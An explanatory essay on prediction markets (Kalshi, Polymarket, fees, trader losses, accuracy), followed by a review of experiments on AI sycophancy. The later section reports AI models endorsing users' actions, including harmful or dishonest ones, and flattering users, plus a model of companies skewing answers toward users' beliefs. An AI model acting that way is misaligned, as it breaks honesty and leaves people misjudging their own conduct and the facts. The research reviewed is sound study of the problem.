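These companies have to compete with general AI assistants. Schwarz told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that prediction markets were quickly losing value because people could get a good answer from an ordinary chatbot, often for free. In Asterisk, he bet that readers who compared Polymarket with the AI assistant Claude on a topic they cared about would prefer Claude's answer, even if it was less accurate. If he is right, a company that sells only more accurate probabilities may lose customers to an assistant that explains its answers well.

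AI forecasters could also help to show why internal markets failed. They do not need employees to place bets, they can explain their reasoning, and managers can consult them in private. If cost was the main problem, organisations would probably now buy many more forecasts about their own plans. But managers who mostly wanted to avoid bad news will find it easier to ignore an AI forecast that nobody else has seen.

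An AI system can't fully replace an internal prediction market, because it doesn't know what employees have kept to themselves. An engineer who expects a project to be late still needs a safe way to say so, and managers still have to want to hear it. Public prediction markets don't need managers who will pay for forecasts, because their revenue comes from people who want to bet.

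## Kalshi and Polymarket: accurate prices paid for by bettors

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest public prediction markets. Their customers bet real money, so the companies earn revenue directly from the people whose bets produce the forecasts. Both were still small in May 2024, when Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish tried to explain why prediction markets had so few customers.

Supporters of prediction markets usually blamed gambling laws for the markets' unpopularity. In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Whitaker and Mazlish argued that American law already allowed markets on most kinds of question and that hardly anyone wanted to trade on them. Only ten contracts on Kalshi had attracted more than $100,000 in trading.

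### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Whitaker and Mazlish divided traders into three groups and argued that prediction markets suited none of them. One group, savers, want their money to grow. Shareholders can all gain when companies prosper, but in a prediction market one trader's gain is another's loss, and fees leave traders as a whole worse off.

Gamblers accept losing on average because betting is fun, but they like quick results and events that already have fans. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, compared with £227,421 on a single match in progress at the Napoli Cup, where no player ranked higher than 87th in the world. Most prediction markets were on obscure events months away.

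The third group, "sharps", make money from better analysis, so they need other people to lose money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a sharp works out that it is worth 60. If $100 of buying pushes the price up to 60 cents, the sharp can expect a profit of about $9 before fees. That won't pay for much research, so the price may stay wrong. Without savers or gamblers, sharps would also have to trade with each other, and each would worry that the other knew more.

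Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that accurate markets on a wide range of important questions would need subsidies, which few people had reason to provide. Prices are public, so people who find them useful can read them without paying. An organisation that needs a forecast can hire one good team, which will also explain its reasoning, instead of subsidising a market. Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to expand dramatically even if every legal obstacle disappeared, though they hoped to be wrong.

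### The boom in trading

In April 2026 customers traded about $24 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket combined, up from under $5 billion the previous September, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). For comparison, Americans bet about $14 billion a month with legal sportsbooks in 2025.

The comparison makes prediction markets look bigger than they are. Pew measured notional volume, which counts every contract at its full $1 payout. Someone who buys 100 contracts at 40 cents stakes $40 but adds $100 to notional volume. If buyers paid 50 cents on average, they staked about $12 billion in April, a little less than sportsbooks took in a typical month.

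The companies' own figures are not comparable either. Kalshi counts the full $1 and Polymarket counts the price paid, according to *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026), a report for the investment firm Contrary. Burch also cites a Columbia University estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy.

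Notional volume on Polymarket US, the company's regulated American exchange, rose from about $4 billion in June 2026 to $14.8 billion in October, as EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) reports. The start of the American football season explains some of the increase. On one Sunday in early November, more than 70% of the exchange's volume came from combination contracts, which resemble sportsbook parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen, such as wins for three different teams.

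Parlays inflate notional volume because they are usually cheap. A customer with $5 can buy 10 contracts on a single game at 50 cents each, which adds $10 to notional volume. The same $5 buys 100 parlay contracts at 5 cents each, which adds $100. Notional volume can therefore rise tenfold when customers switch from single games to parlays, even if they stake no more money. The October figure is good evidence that Polymarket US grew quickly, but not that its customers staked close to $14.8 billion.

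### What people bet on

The table shows each subject's share of trading from July 2024 to spring 2026, according to Pew. The Polymarket column covers only the company's larger international exchange.

| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

Kalshi began offering sports contracts in December 2024. In the week ending June 15, 2026, during the NBA Finals and the football World Cup, it handled almost $9 billion in trades, and sports accounted for 87% of them. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said in an interview that month that sports' share had been falling, citing 53% for one week in June. SGI Europe, a trade publication for the sporting goods industry, found that this figure left out a category that Kalshi calls "Exotics". All 100 of the Exotics records it could examine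 were sports contracts, mostly parlays. With Exotics included, sports' share for the same week was 85%. Burch puts parlays at 20–25% of Kalshi's volume.

Politics is a better test of whether people will trade on matters of public importance. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) counted election trading from July 2024 to the day after the 2026 vote.

| Office | 2024 elections | 2026 elections |
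|---|---|---|
| President | $7,962 million | none |
| Congress | $379 million | $1,872 million |
| Governor | $4 million | $638 million |
| Other | $112 million | $181 million |
| Total | $8,458 million | $2,692 million |

The total fell by two-thirds, but only because 2026 had no presidential race. Trading on all other offices rose more than fivefold. Interest in politics has therefore grown with the platforms, though from a low base. All the trading on the midterms equals between three and four days of the two platforms' total volume in April 2026.

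### Where the argument failed and where it held

Whitaker and Mazlish were wrong to think that removing legal obstacles would make little difference. Their essay had listed "gaming" among the subjects that federal rules prohibited. Prediction markets grew rapidly after Kalshi began to offer sports contracts and the government let it continue. The political commentator Richard Hanania, who says the essay changed his mind about prediction markets, agrees that de facto legalisation disproved its main claim.

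But the laws had mainly held back sports betting. Burch cites Morgan Stanley data showing that people use Kalshi mostly in states without legal online sportsbooks. Sportsbook companies also report losing hardly any business in states where they operate, though Kalshi disputes this. If customers had been waiting for a better source of probabilities, they would presumably have wanted it in every state.

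Whitaker and Mazlish were right about what gamblers like but underestimated how easily an exchange could supply it. As Hanania points out, a platform can list endless questions that resolve quickly, and plenty of people will also gamble on things other than sports. The sharps followed the gamblers, and Hudson River Trading, a trading firm, joined a funding round in autumn 2026 that valued Kalshi at $40 billion.

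The argument about savers has held up, even though Polymarket pays customers about 4% interest on deposits, which reduces the cost of waiting for a result. Whitaker and Mazlish had considered this possibility, and replied that even with interest, a prediction market, where every bet has a loser, would not be a better investment than an ordinary savings product.

Their doubts about important but unexciting questions have also mostly proved right. Hanania sees little betting on fundamental questions, such as which economic policies lead to growth. Such bets can take years to settle, and most people who care about the questions would be betting against others who know just as much.

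People will evidently bet on a distant event if it is famous enough. Trading on the 2028 presidential election had already reached $3.1 billion two years in advance. But that figure is notional volume, which again overstates the money at stake. Many of these trades are on who will win each party's nomination, and a contract on an outsider may cost only a cent or two while counting as $1.

### What Kalshi charges for

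Kalshi charges a fee on each trade. For C contracts at P dollars each, the general fee is 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), which Kalshi rounds up to the next cent. The table shows the fee on 100 contracts.

| Price per contract | Buyer's stake | Fee | Fee as a share of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $10 | $0.63 | 6.3% |
| 50 cents | $50 | $1.75 | 3.5% |
| 90 cents | $90 | $0.63 | 0.7% |

P × (1 − P) is also the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast of P. Kalshi therefore earns the most per contract at 50 cents, when the price is least informative, and almost nothing once the result is nearly certain.

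Kalshi's fee does not depend on what the forecast is worth to anyone. If people trade 20,000 contracts at 50 cents on whether regulators will approve a drug, Kalshi charges $350, even if a hospital uses the price to avoid a $1 million mistake. If people trade 10 million contracts at the same price on a football game whose winner nobody needs to know in advance, Kalshi charges $175,000.

Sports brought in $235 million of Kalshi's $264 million in fees in 2025, or 89%, according to a Yahoo Finance calculation reported by SGI Europe. By May 2026 Kalshi was collecting $138 million a month, compared with $28 million for Polymarket. In November Polymarket told CNBC that its revenue was running at more than $1.8 billion a year. That figure projects current revenue over 12 months, so a busy football season can inflate it.

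Polymarket charged no fees on most trades until March 2026. It now charges people who accept an offer, but not people who post one. The rate depends on the subject and is highest for crypto and lower for sports. Polymarket still earns no trading fees from questions about geopolitics and world events, whose prices may be the most useful to outsiders.

Mansour told the same interviewer that 80% of Kalshi's users never trade. Some probably opened an account and lost interest, but others must come to look at the prices, which gives them Kalshi's forecasts for free.

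### Who loses the money

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, economists at London Business School and Yale, studied Polymarket in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (April 2026). They examined $13.76 billion in trades by 1.72 million accounts on 98,906 events between 2023 and 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Because a lucky trader can make as much money as a skilled one, they compared the direction of people's actual trades with that of random trades.

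Only 3.14% of accounts were skilled by this test. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that these accounts and market makers, who offer to both buy and sell and make up another 0.1% of accounts, took more than 30% of the profits. When the economists checked the skilled accounts on trades not used to identify them, 44% still passed, so the group probably includes some lucky traders.

Wilkins reports in *If You Bet on Polymarket* that a little over two-thirds of accounts lost money. Nearly 30% at least broke even without showing any skill. Their owners may easily conclude that they are good at forecasting, because profit is a much noisier measure of accuracy than a Brier score over many questions.

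*Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites a study that suggests profits are more concentrated, with the top 1% of Polymarket's profitable users taking 76.5% of all profits. The two figures are compatible because the larger one comes from ranking users by how much they won, and a few very large bets can put someone at the top regardless of skill.

Ordinary Kalshi users had lost half a billion dollars by July 2026, mainly to professional traders, according to Lipton and Odusola's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026). That total is far smaller than the roughly $17 billion that American sportsbooks kept from their customers' bets in 2025 alone. But losses per dollar staked are a more useful comparison, and Lipton and Odusola argue that ordinary users often do worse on Kalshi than in traditional gambling.

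Mansour describes Kalshi as cheaper than sportsbooks because it charges about 1% while they take 15–20%. Burch puts the sportsbooks' actual 2025 average at about 10%. More importantly, Kalshi's fee is only part of what its customers lose. A sportsbook's margin includes everything its customers lose as a group, but on an exchange most of the loss can go to other traders. A customer who keeps buying at bad prices from a professional can lose heavily even if the exchange charges nothing.

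The New York City Council has been investigating how four platforms, including Kalshi and Polymarket, market themselves to young people. In preliminary findings published on November 24, 2026, it reported that Kalshi users aged 18 to 20 had net losses of $8.9 million (Tupikova, 2026, *NYC Council Says Kalshi Users Aged 18 to 20 Lost $8.9m*). It also found that losses fell disproportionately on young people, and on individuals compared with institutions (The Riverdale Press, 2026, *City council findings on prediction markets*). The council will question the companies on December 14. A Manhattan judge has temporarily barred New Yorkers under 21 from betting on sports through Kalshi (Ramsay, 2026, *Early Addition*).

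### What the losers are buying

Young men are the most likely to use prediction markets. In an April 2026 poll, 14% of Americans and 39% of men aged 18 to 34 said they used them (Harty and Cousens, 2026, *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It*). Many hope to make money. CBS News interviewed a user who had deposited $2,500 and had $1,700 left after a run of losses.

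Polymarket's advertising also appealed to this hope. Burch describes an investigation that found Polymarket had paid online creators thousands of dollars a month to stage bets on copies of its site. Of more than 1,000 videos, over 10% showed invented winnings, totaling nearly $900,000. The same bets on the real exchange would have lost more than $166,000. Polymarket said it would audit its promotional content. It would have had little reason to fake winning bets if it thought its customers wanted accurate probabilities.

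Some people seem to pay for the pleasure of backing their own side. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Kalshi's traders during the 2024 presidential election. The group whose trading looked most like political expression had the lowest returns, and 73% of its members bet on Kamala Harris. Belief utility could explain such bets, though some of these traders may have just made a bad forecast. Among people who had made more than 100 trades, neither sex nor age made a significant difference to which way they bet, so the paper concludes that most traders were not just buying the outcome they preferred.

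The desire for accuracy alone does not explain why people bet billions of dollars, since those who want practice can get it for free on Metaculus or with play money. Some traders may still value the discipline of betting, which is a good way to find out how much one knows.

### How accurate the prices are

The losses help to make prices accurate. The London Business School and Yale economists found that the skilled minority react first to news and tend to push prices towards the right answer. The other accounts produce most of the trading without systematically improving the price, but their losses help to provide the profits that make research worthwhile for the skilled traders. Whitaker and Mazlish described this process, and gamblers supply the money that the two had expected to be missing.

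The same economists compared prediction markets with professional analysts in a separate paper. They used contracts that pay $1 if a company's quarterly earnings beat the average analyst forecast. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the economists writes that the markets were right about 78% of outcomes one day before the announcement, and the analysts about 62%. These figures should also be compared with the results of betting "yes" every time, which might do well too because companies often beat the average forecast. But *Financial Prediction Markets*, by Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues, reports that market prices also contained information that analysts' forecasts did not. The market prices helped predict how share prices would react to the announcement, although they overreacted in the short term.

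Kalshi's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest-rate decisions are at least as good as those of Wall Street analysts, according to a working paper that Burch cites. Some of this information was available elsewhere. In 2024, Kalshi's three most popular markets were about US interest rates, which investors could already trade in futures markets.

The evidence on elections is mixed. In 2022, Metaculus, the play-money site Manifold and the polling site 538 all predicted the US midterms better than Polymarket and another real-money market, PredictIt, according to research that Whitaker and Mazlish cite. In the 2024 national presidential race, Kalshi, Polymarket and bookmakers all beat every forecaster who relied on polls. The markets had grown by then, and the extra money may have made them more accurate. But one presidential race is very little evidence. If one forecaster gives the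 winner a 60% chance and another gives 50%, the first will have a better Brier score even if 50% was the more sensible estimate.

Prices on unpopular questions are less reliable. A rich trader can cheaply move the price in a thinly traded market, and traders have given implausibly high odds to events such as the return of Christ. Sports bettors' losses don't make these prices more accurate, because that money rewards people for studying sports. For prices on drug approvals to be accurate, either someone has to lose money betting on them or a sponsor has to pay.

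Some accuracy also comes from bettors who already know the answer. Burch recounts accusations that a Google employee made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket and that an American soldier made over $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Such trades can make a price more accurate while taking money from the bettors on the other side. Kalshi and Polymarket ban insider trading, partly because customers will leave if they think they are betting against insiders. An exchange that earns its money from trading may therefore have to give up some accuracy to keep its bettors.

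### Selling the prices

Some people who use the prices to make decisions, rather than to bet, do pay for them. Polymarket sells live data to hedge funds, news organisations and AI developers, according to Burch. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange and has invested in Polymarket, sends Polymarket's probabilities to traders as "market signals". Kalshi supplies data to Bloomberg and others. Oil traders told reporters that forecasts of geopolitical events were influencing oil prices.

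Financial firms are the clearest example of people paying for accurate prices, because an inaccurate probability can lose them money. They also pay for speed and convenience. Anyone can look up a price on Polymarket's website for free, but a fund that trades within seconds needs a direct feed. One trader noted that very large bets sometimes appear minutes before a major announcement. A fund could profit from spotting such a bet even if the prices were usually no better than other forecasts.

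Deals with news organisations are harder to interpret. CNN and CNBC show Kalshi's probabilities, and in January 2026 Dow Jones agreed to carry Polymarket's data in The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and other publications (Investment Officer, 2026). But CNBC has disclosed that its relationship with Kalshi includes a minority investment and finding customers for the exchange, so a price on a news programme can be an advertisement as well as information. In such deals the exchange may be paying the broadcaster, so they are weak evidence that anyone is paying for accuracy.

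Newsworthiness may matter more than accuracy. *Whether Is Not When* cites Ibrahim and Zaki's finding that news outlets mention a market more often in the days after its price moves sharply. A price that has stayed at 8% for six months may be an excellent forecast, but it isn't very newsworthy.

Neither company has published its income from data, but Kalshi's can't be very large relative to its fees. Kalshi collected $138 million in fees in May 2026, an annual rate of about $1.65 billion, and the research firm Sacra estimated its total revenue in June at an annual rate of about $2 billion. The difference includes interest on customers' deposits as well as data sales, and some of it probably reflects extra fees from the World Cup. The exchanges do sell their prices despite the free-rider problem, but the problem helps explain why most of their income comes from bettors.

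This arrangement may not last. Burch argues that customers who keep losing will eventually leave, taking with them the money that attracts skilled traders. Sportsbooks can set their odds to control how many customers win, and they often cut off the most successful ones. An exchange needs successful traders to keep its prices accurate and its markets busy, so it can't protect its other customers in the same way.

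Bettors at least find out when they are wrong, because every contract has a deadline and a result. People who ask an AI assistant about a political argument or a quarrel with a friend rarely get such a clear result, so they may never learn that an agreeable answer was wrong.

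## Experiments on whether people prefer an AI that agrees with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do, then tested how people respond to such approval (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

### How often AI models take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, more than 11,000 messages. About 3,000 were requests for personal advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are "the asshole". The forum's voters had decided that the writer was in every one of these cases. The other 6,560 described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work.

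Another AI model judged whether each reply endorsed the user's action. The endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no clear position. A model that endorsed 60 actions, criticised 20 and took no position on 20 would have a rate of 75%.

A reply can count as an endorsement if it takes the user's side, even when it contradicts what they wrote. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

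Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39% on requests for advice. The models' average on those requests would then be about 87%, compared with about 58% if the figure were a relative increase. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

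Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a draft with the same title that the human replies came from popular Reddit answers and professional advice columnists. Strangers and columnists may be blunter than friends, so the comparison doesn't show that AI models are more agreeable than the people users would otherwise ask.

### Three experiments on quarrels

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In another experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

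The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, varying tone | Imagined dilemma, varying source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
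| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, the sycophantic assistant made people feel 25% more in the right, 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising, and 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were smaller than in the imagined dilemmas, perhaps because people had already formed a view of a conflict they had lived through. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of the messages people wrote to the other person after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

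The researchers tested whether tone mattered by writing some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace. In the experiment that varied the source, everyone read AI-written replies, but some people thought a person had written them. Those people rated the replies 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted them more, though they were no more influenced by them than people who saw the replies labelled as AI. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore lower their opinion of it without making them less likely to believe it.

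These results don't establish that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. In the live chats, the researchers told the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 draft. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in those conflicts, so the critical assistant was not necessarily more accurate. Cheng and colleagues also considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

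### Choosing between three assistants

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person had a short conversation with each of three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. They then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

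People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two assistants were chosen 25% and 20% of the time. The order in which people tried the assistants didn't affect the result.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the rest to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Compared with them, people who chose the challenging assistant found their choice less easy to talk to but were more likely to praise its objectivity. Most people therefore seem to have chosen an assistant for pleasant conversation, though 45% preferred one that did not take their side.

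The neutral assistant was also less supportive than the products people normally use, because the researchers had an AI model remove any validating language from ordinary replies. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would prefer a sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one.

The same team ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, rather than letting them choose. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

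People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, so novelty does not explain the effect. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the assistant as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral assistant. People with the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

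People say they want something different from an AI. In another of the team's experiments, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal problem. They considered understanding and validation much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice equally from both. A company that relied on such a survey might build an assistant that focused on practical advice, then find that users preferred a more sympathetic competitor.

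### Whether extra flattery attracts users

Commercial assistants are already agreeable, so a company needs to know what would happen if it made its own assistant more or less agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" version, which was designed to follow the evidence even when the user would prefer another answer.

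The researchers tested all four versions on questions that often get false answers, while a simulated user kept arguing for the false answer. They then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version, with which they discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
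| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for the objective version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |

The people who rated the assistants did not see the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They discussed questions of opinion, where it is hard to tell whether an assistant is reliable. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were of similar quality in every group.

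A larger experiment gave people a choice with small but real consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 Americans, who each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. They talked to an ordinary assistant before some decisions, a more sycophantic one before others, and neither before the rest. On average, 62% of the ordinary assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the sycophantic one's.

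After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants. Participants chose to keep the more sycophantic assistant 1.5 percentage points less often (p < 0.10) and found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The underlying model had a larger effect on their choices. They chose to keep GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points.

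People may want less flattery when deciding how to invest than when upset about a friend. But Naveed and Fain also found no benefit from extra sycophancy, and their participants were discussing political opinions. The experiments that found a clear preference for sycophancy compared sycophantic assistants with neutral or critical ones. Together, the results suggest that people like some approval and that ordinary assistants already provide about as much as most users want.

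Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of the market supports this explanation. They sent standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance has not grown since 2024. A company might gain nothing by making its assistant more flattering but could still lose customers by removing most of the flattery.

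These averages also hide differences between users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained online that ChatGPT never challenged them, and others who credited its validation with improving their mental health. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, so the study doesn't show how common each view is. But the 45% who turned down the sycophantic assistant in the choice experiment could be a large market for a more balanced one.

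### Friendliness without agreement

An assistant can be friendly without agreeing with the user, and vice versa. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four assistants. Two assistants praised the user and two kept a neutral tone. In each pair, one adopted the user's opinion and the other presented both sides.

In the paper's example of full-blown sycophancy, a user calls driverless cars risky. The assistant replies, "You are absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective!" and then drops its earlier, balanced view. The table shows how authentic each combination seemed to people, on a scale from 1 to 7.

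| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made an assistant seem more authentic if its tone was neutral, but less authentic if it was complimentary. People trusted an assistant more when it seemed authentic. Users therefore appear to trust an assistant less when its flattery is obvious. This gives companies little reason to remove subtler flattery, in which the assistant calmly leaves out arguments against the user's view.

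The result needs replication, because the difference in tone was slight. For qualities such as warmth and encouragement, people rated the complimentary assistants 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. But Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their imagined dilemmas, where taking the user's side increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm.

The figures are encouraging for a company that wants to sell a truth-tracking assistant. The assistant that complimented users and presented both sides seemed about as authentic as the one that agreed with them in a neutral tone. Praise also increased trust by making the assistant seem more like a person. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant may have received low ratings partly because of its manner. Their instructions changed both how much it agreed and how it spoke, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the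 two.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in all. An experiment on politics separated validation from the selection of facts. Some of the chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the user (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Validation made conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. A company might keep much of what users enjoy by having its assistant acknowledge their feelings while giving them the facts on both sides.

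### When users can check the answer

People tolerate sycophancy less when they can see the mistakes it causes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people answered factual questions with the help of either standard ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. They had to use it at first but could later stop. Those with the sycophantic version trusted it less and were less willing to keep using it. The sample was small and the models are now old, but the experiment measured whether people kept using the assistant as well as what they said about it.

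Making a correct answer available is not enough if users don't notice that theirs is wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower and look for examples that fit. Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% discovered the rule, nearly five times the share among people who talked to an ordinary GPT chatbot, whose examples gave them little reason to doubt their guess. The ordinary chatbot did no better than one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

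Even users who care only about accuracy may end up with a sycophantic assistant, because of how they check its answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to seem as reliable as advertised. Users don't know how reliable the assistant is on their topic, and they are more likely to check an answer that surprises them.

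Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, whether its answer is surprising or expected. Users check half of the surprising answers but only one in 20 of the expected ones. They will catch five errors in every 100 surprising answers and one in every 200 expected ones. The company can therefore make its assistant look more reliable by moving answers closer to what users already believe, even if users get no pleasure from agreement.

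If users check every answer equally often, the company in the model instead exaggerates how much the evidence departs from their beliefs. No pattern of checking in the model makes complete honesty the company's best policy. This theoretical result doesn't prove that any company behaves this way, but it shows that companies won't necessarily supply accuracy even when users want it.

### Mistaking agreement for accuracy

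Some people who choose a sycophantic assistant may believe it is the accurate one. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that validated their political views to chatbots that challenged them. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. In the experiments on quarrels, people often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Choosing a sycophantic assistant is therefore only weak evidence that someone doesn't care about the truth.

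Sycophancy can also make people less aware that they need help. Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political opinions and more likely to rate themselves above average for traits such as intelligence. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people became less confident after 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. This loss of confidence would be an improvement for people who had been too sure, but it is as hard to advertise as the low scores that calibration training tends to produce.

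Ordinary assistants seem to do less harm than those told to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from chatbots without special instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, talking to an ordinary assistant brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the assistant to push people further apart.

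The ordinary assistant also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People became more confident too, and their improved accuracy justified at least some of the increase. The assistant favoured the user's side, but it still supplied facts and counterarguments that people had not considered. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, almost all of the convergence disappeared.

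An ordinary assistant can therefore be both sycophantic and useful. A customer who pays for one may want its information and tolerate the flattery, or the other way round.

### From preferences to payments

Most of these experiments measured ratings or intentions, and nobody had to pay to keep using an assistant. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring payment by asking 530 people from 52 countries for the most they would pay, between $0 and $10, for a weekly subscription. The bids were hypothetical, and people often overstate what they would pay.

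The participants compared four versions of Llama, Meta's AI model. One was the standard model, and another received a written description of the user. The other two had received preference-based training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly or choose over others. One of these learned from the pooled preferences of many people, and the other also adapted to the individual user.

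| Version | Average weekly bid compared with the standard model |
|---|---|
| Trained on preferences and adapted to the user | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | +$0.33 |
| Given a description of the user | −$0.22 |

The trained versions were more sycophantic, but they also gave longer and more specific answers, so the higher bids cannot be attributed to flattery alone. A rough calculation suggests that sycophancy explains about 1.1 points of the trained versions' seven-point advantage in users' ratings out of 100. On average, the two trained versions scored half a point higher for sycophancy than the other two on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a 2.25-point increase in ratings, after controlling for length and other traits.

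If bids followed the same pattern, sycophancy would account for about 8 cents of the 49-cent difference between the average bids for the two pairs. More specific answers would account for about twice as much. These estimates are based on correlations, so the true effect of sycophancy could be larger or smaller. But on these figures, a company would gain more from making its answers more specific than from making them more sycophantic.

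People bid more for the version trained on pooled preferences than for the standard model, but they did not write more to it.

Retention is a better test of demand, and the three-week experiment gives a hint about it. About 84% of the people with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. If people strongly preferred flattery, fewer of those who received it should have dropped out. However, participants were paid and got a $10 bonus for finishing, so they had a good reason to stay even with an assistant they disliked.

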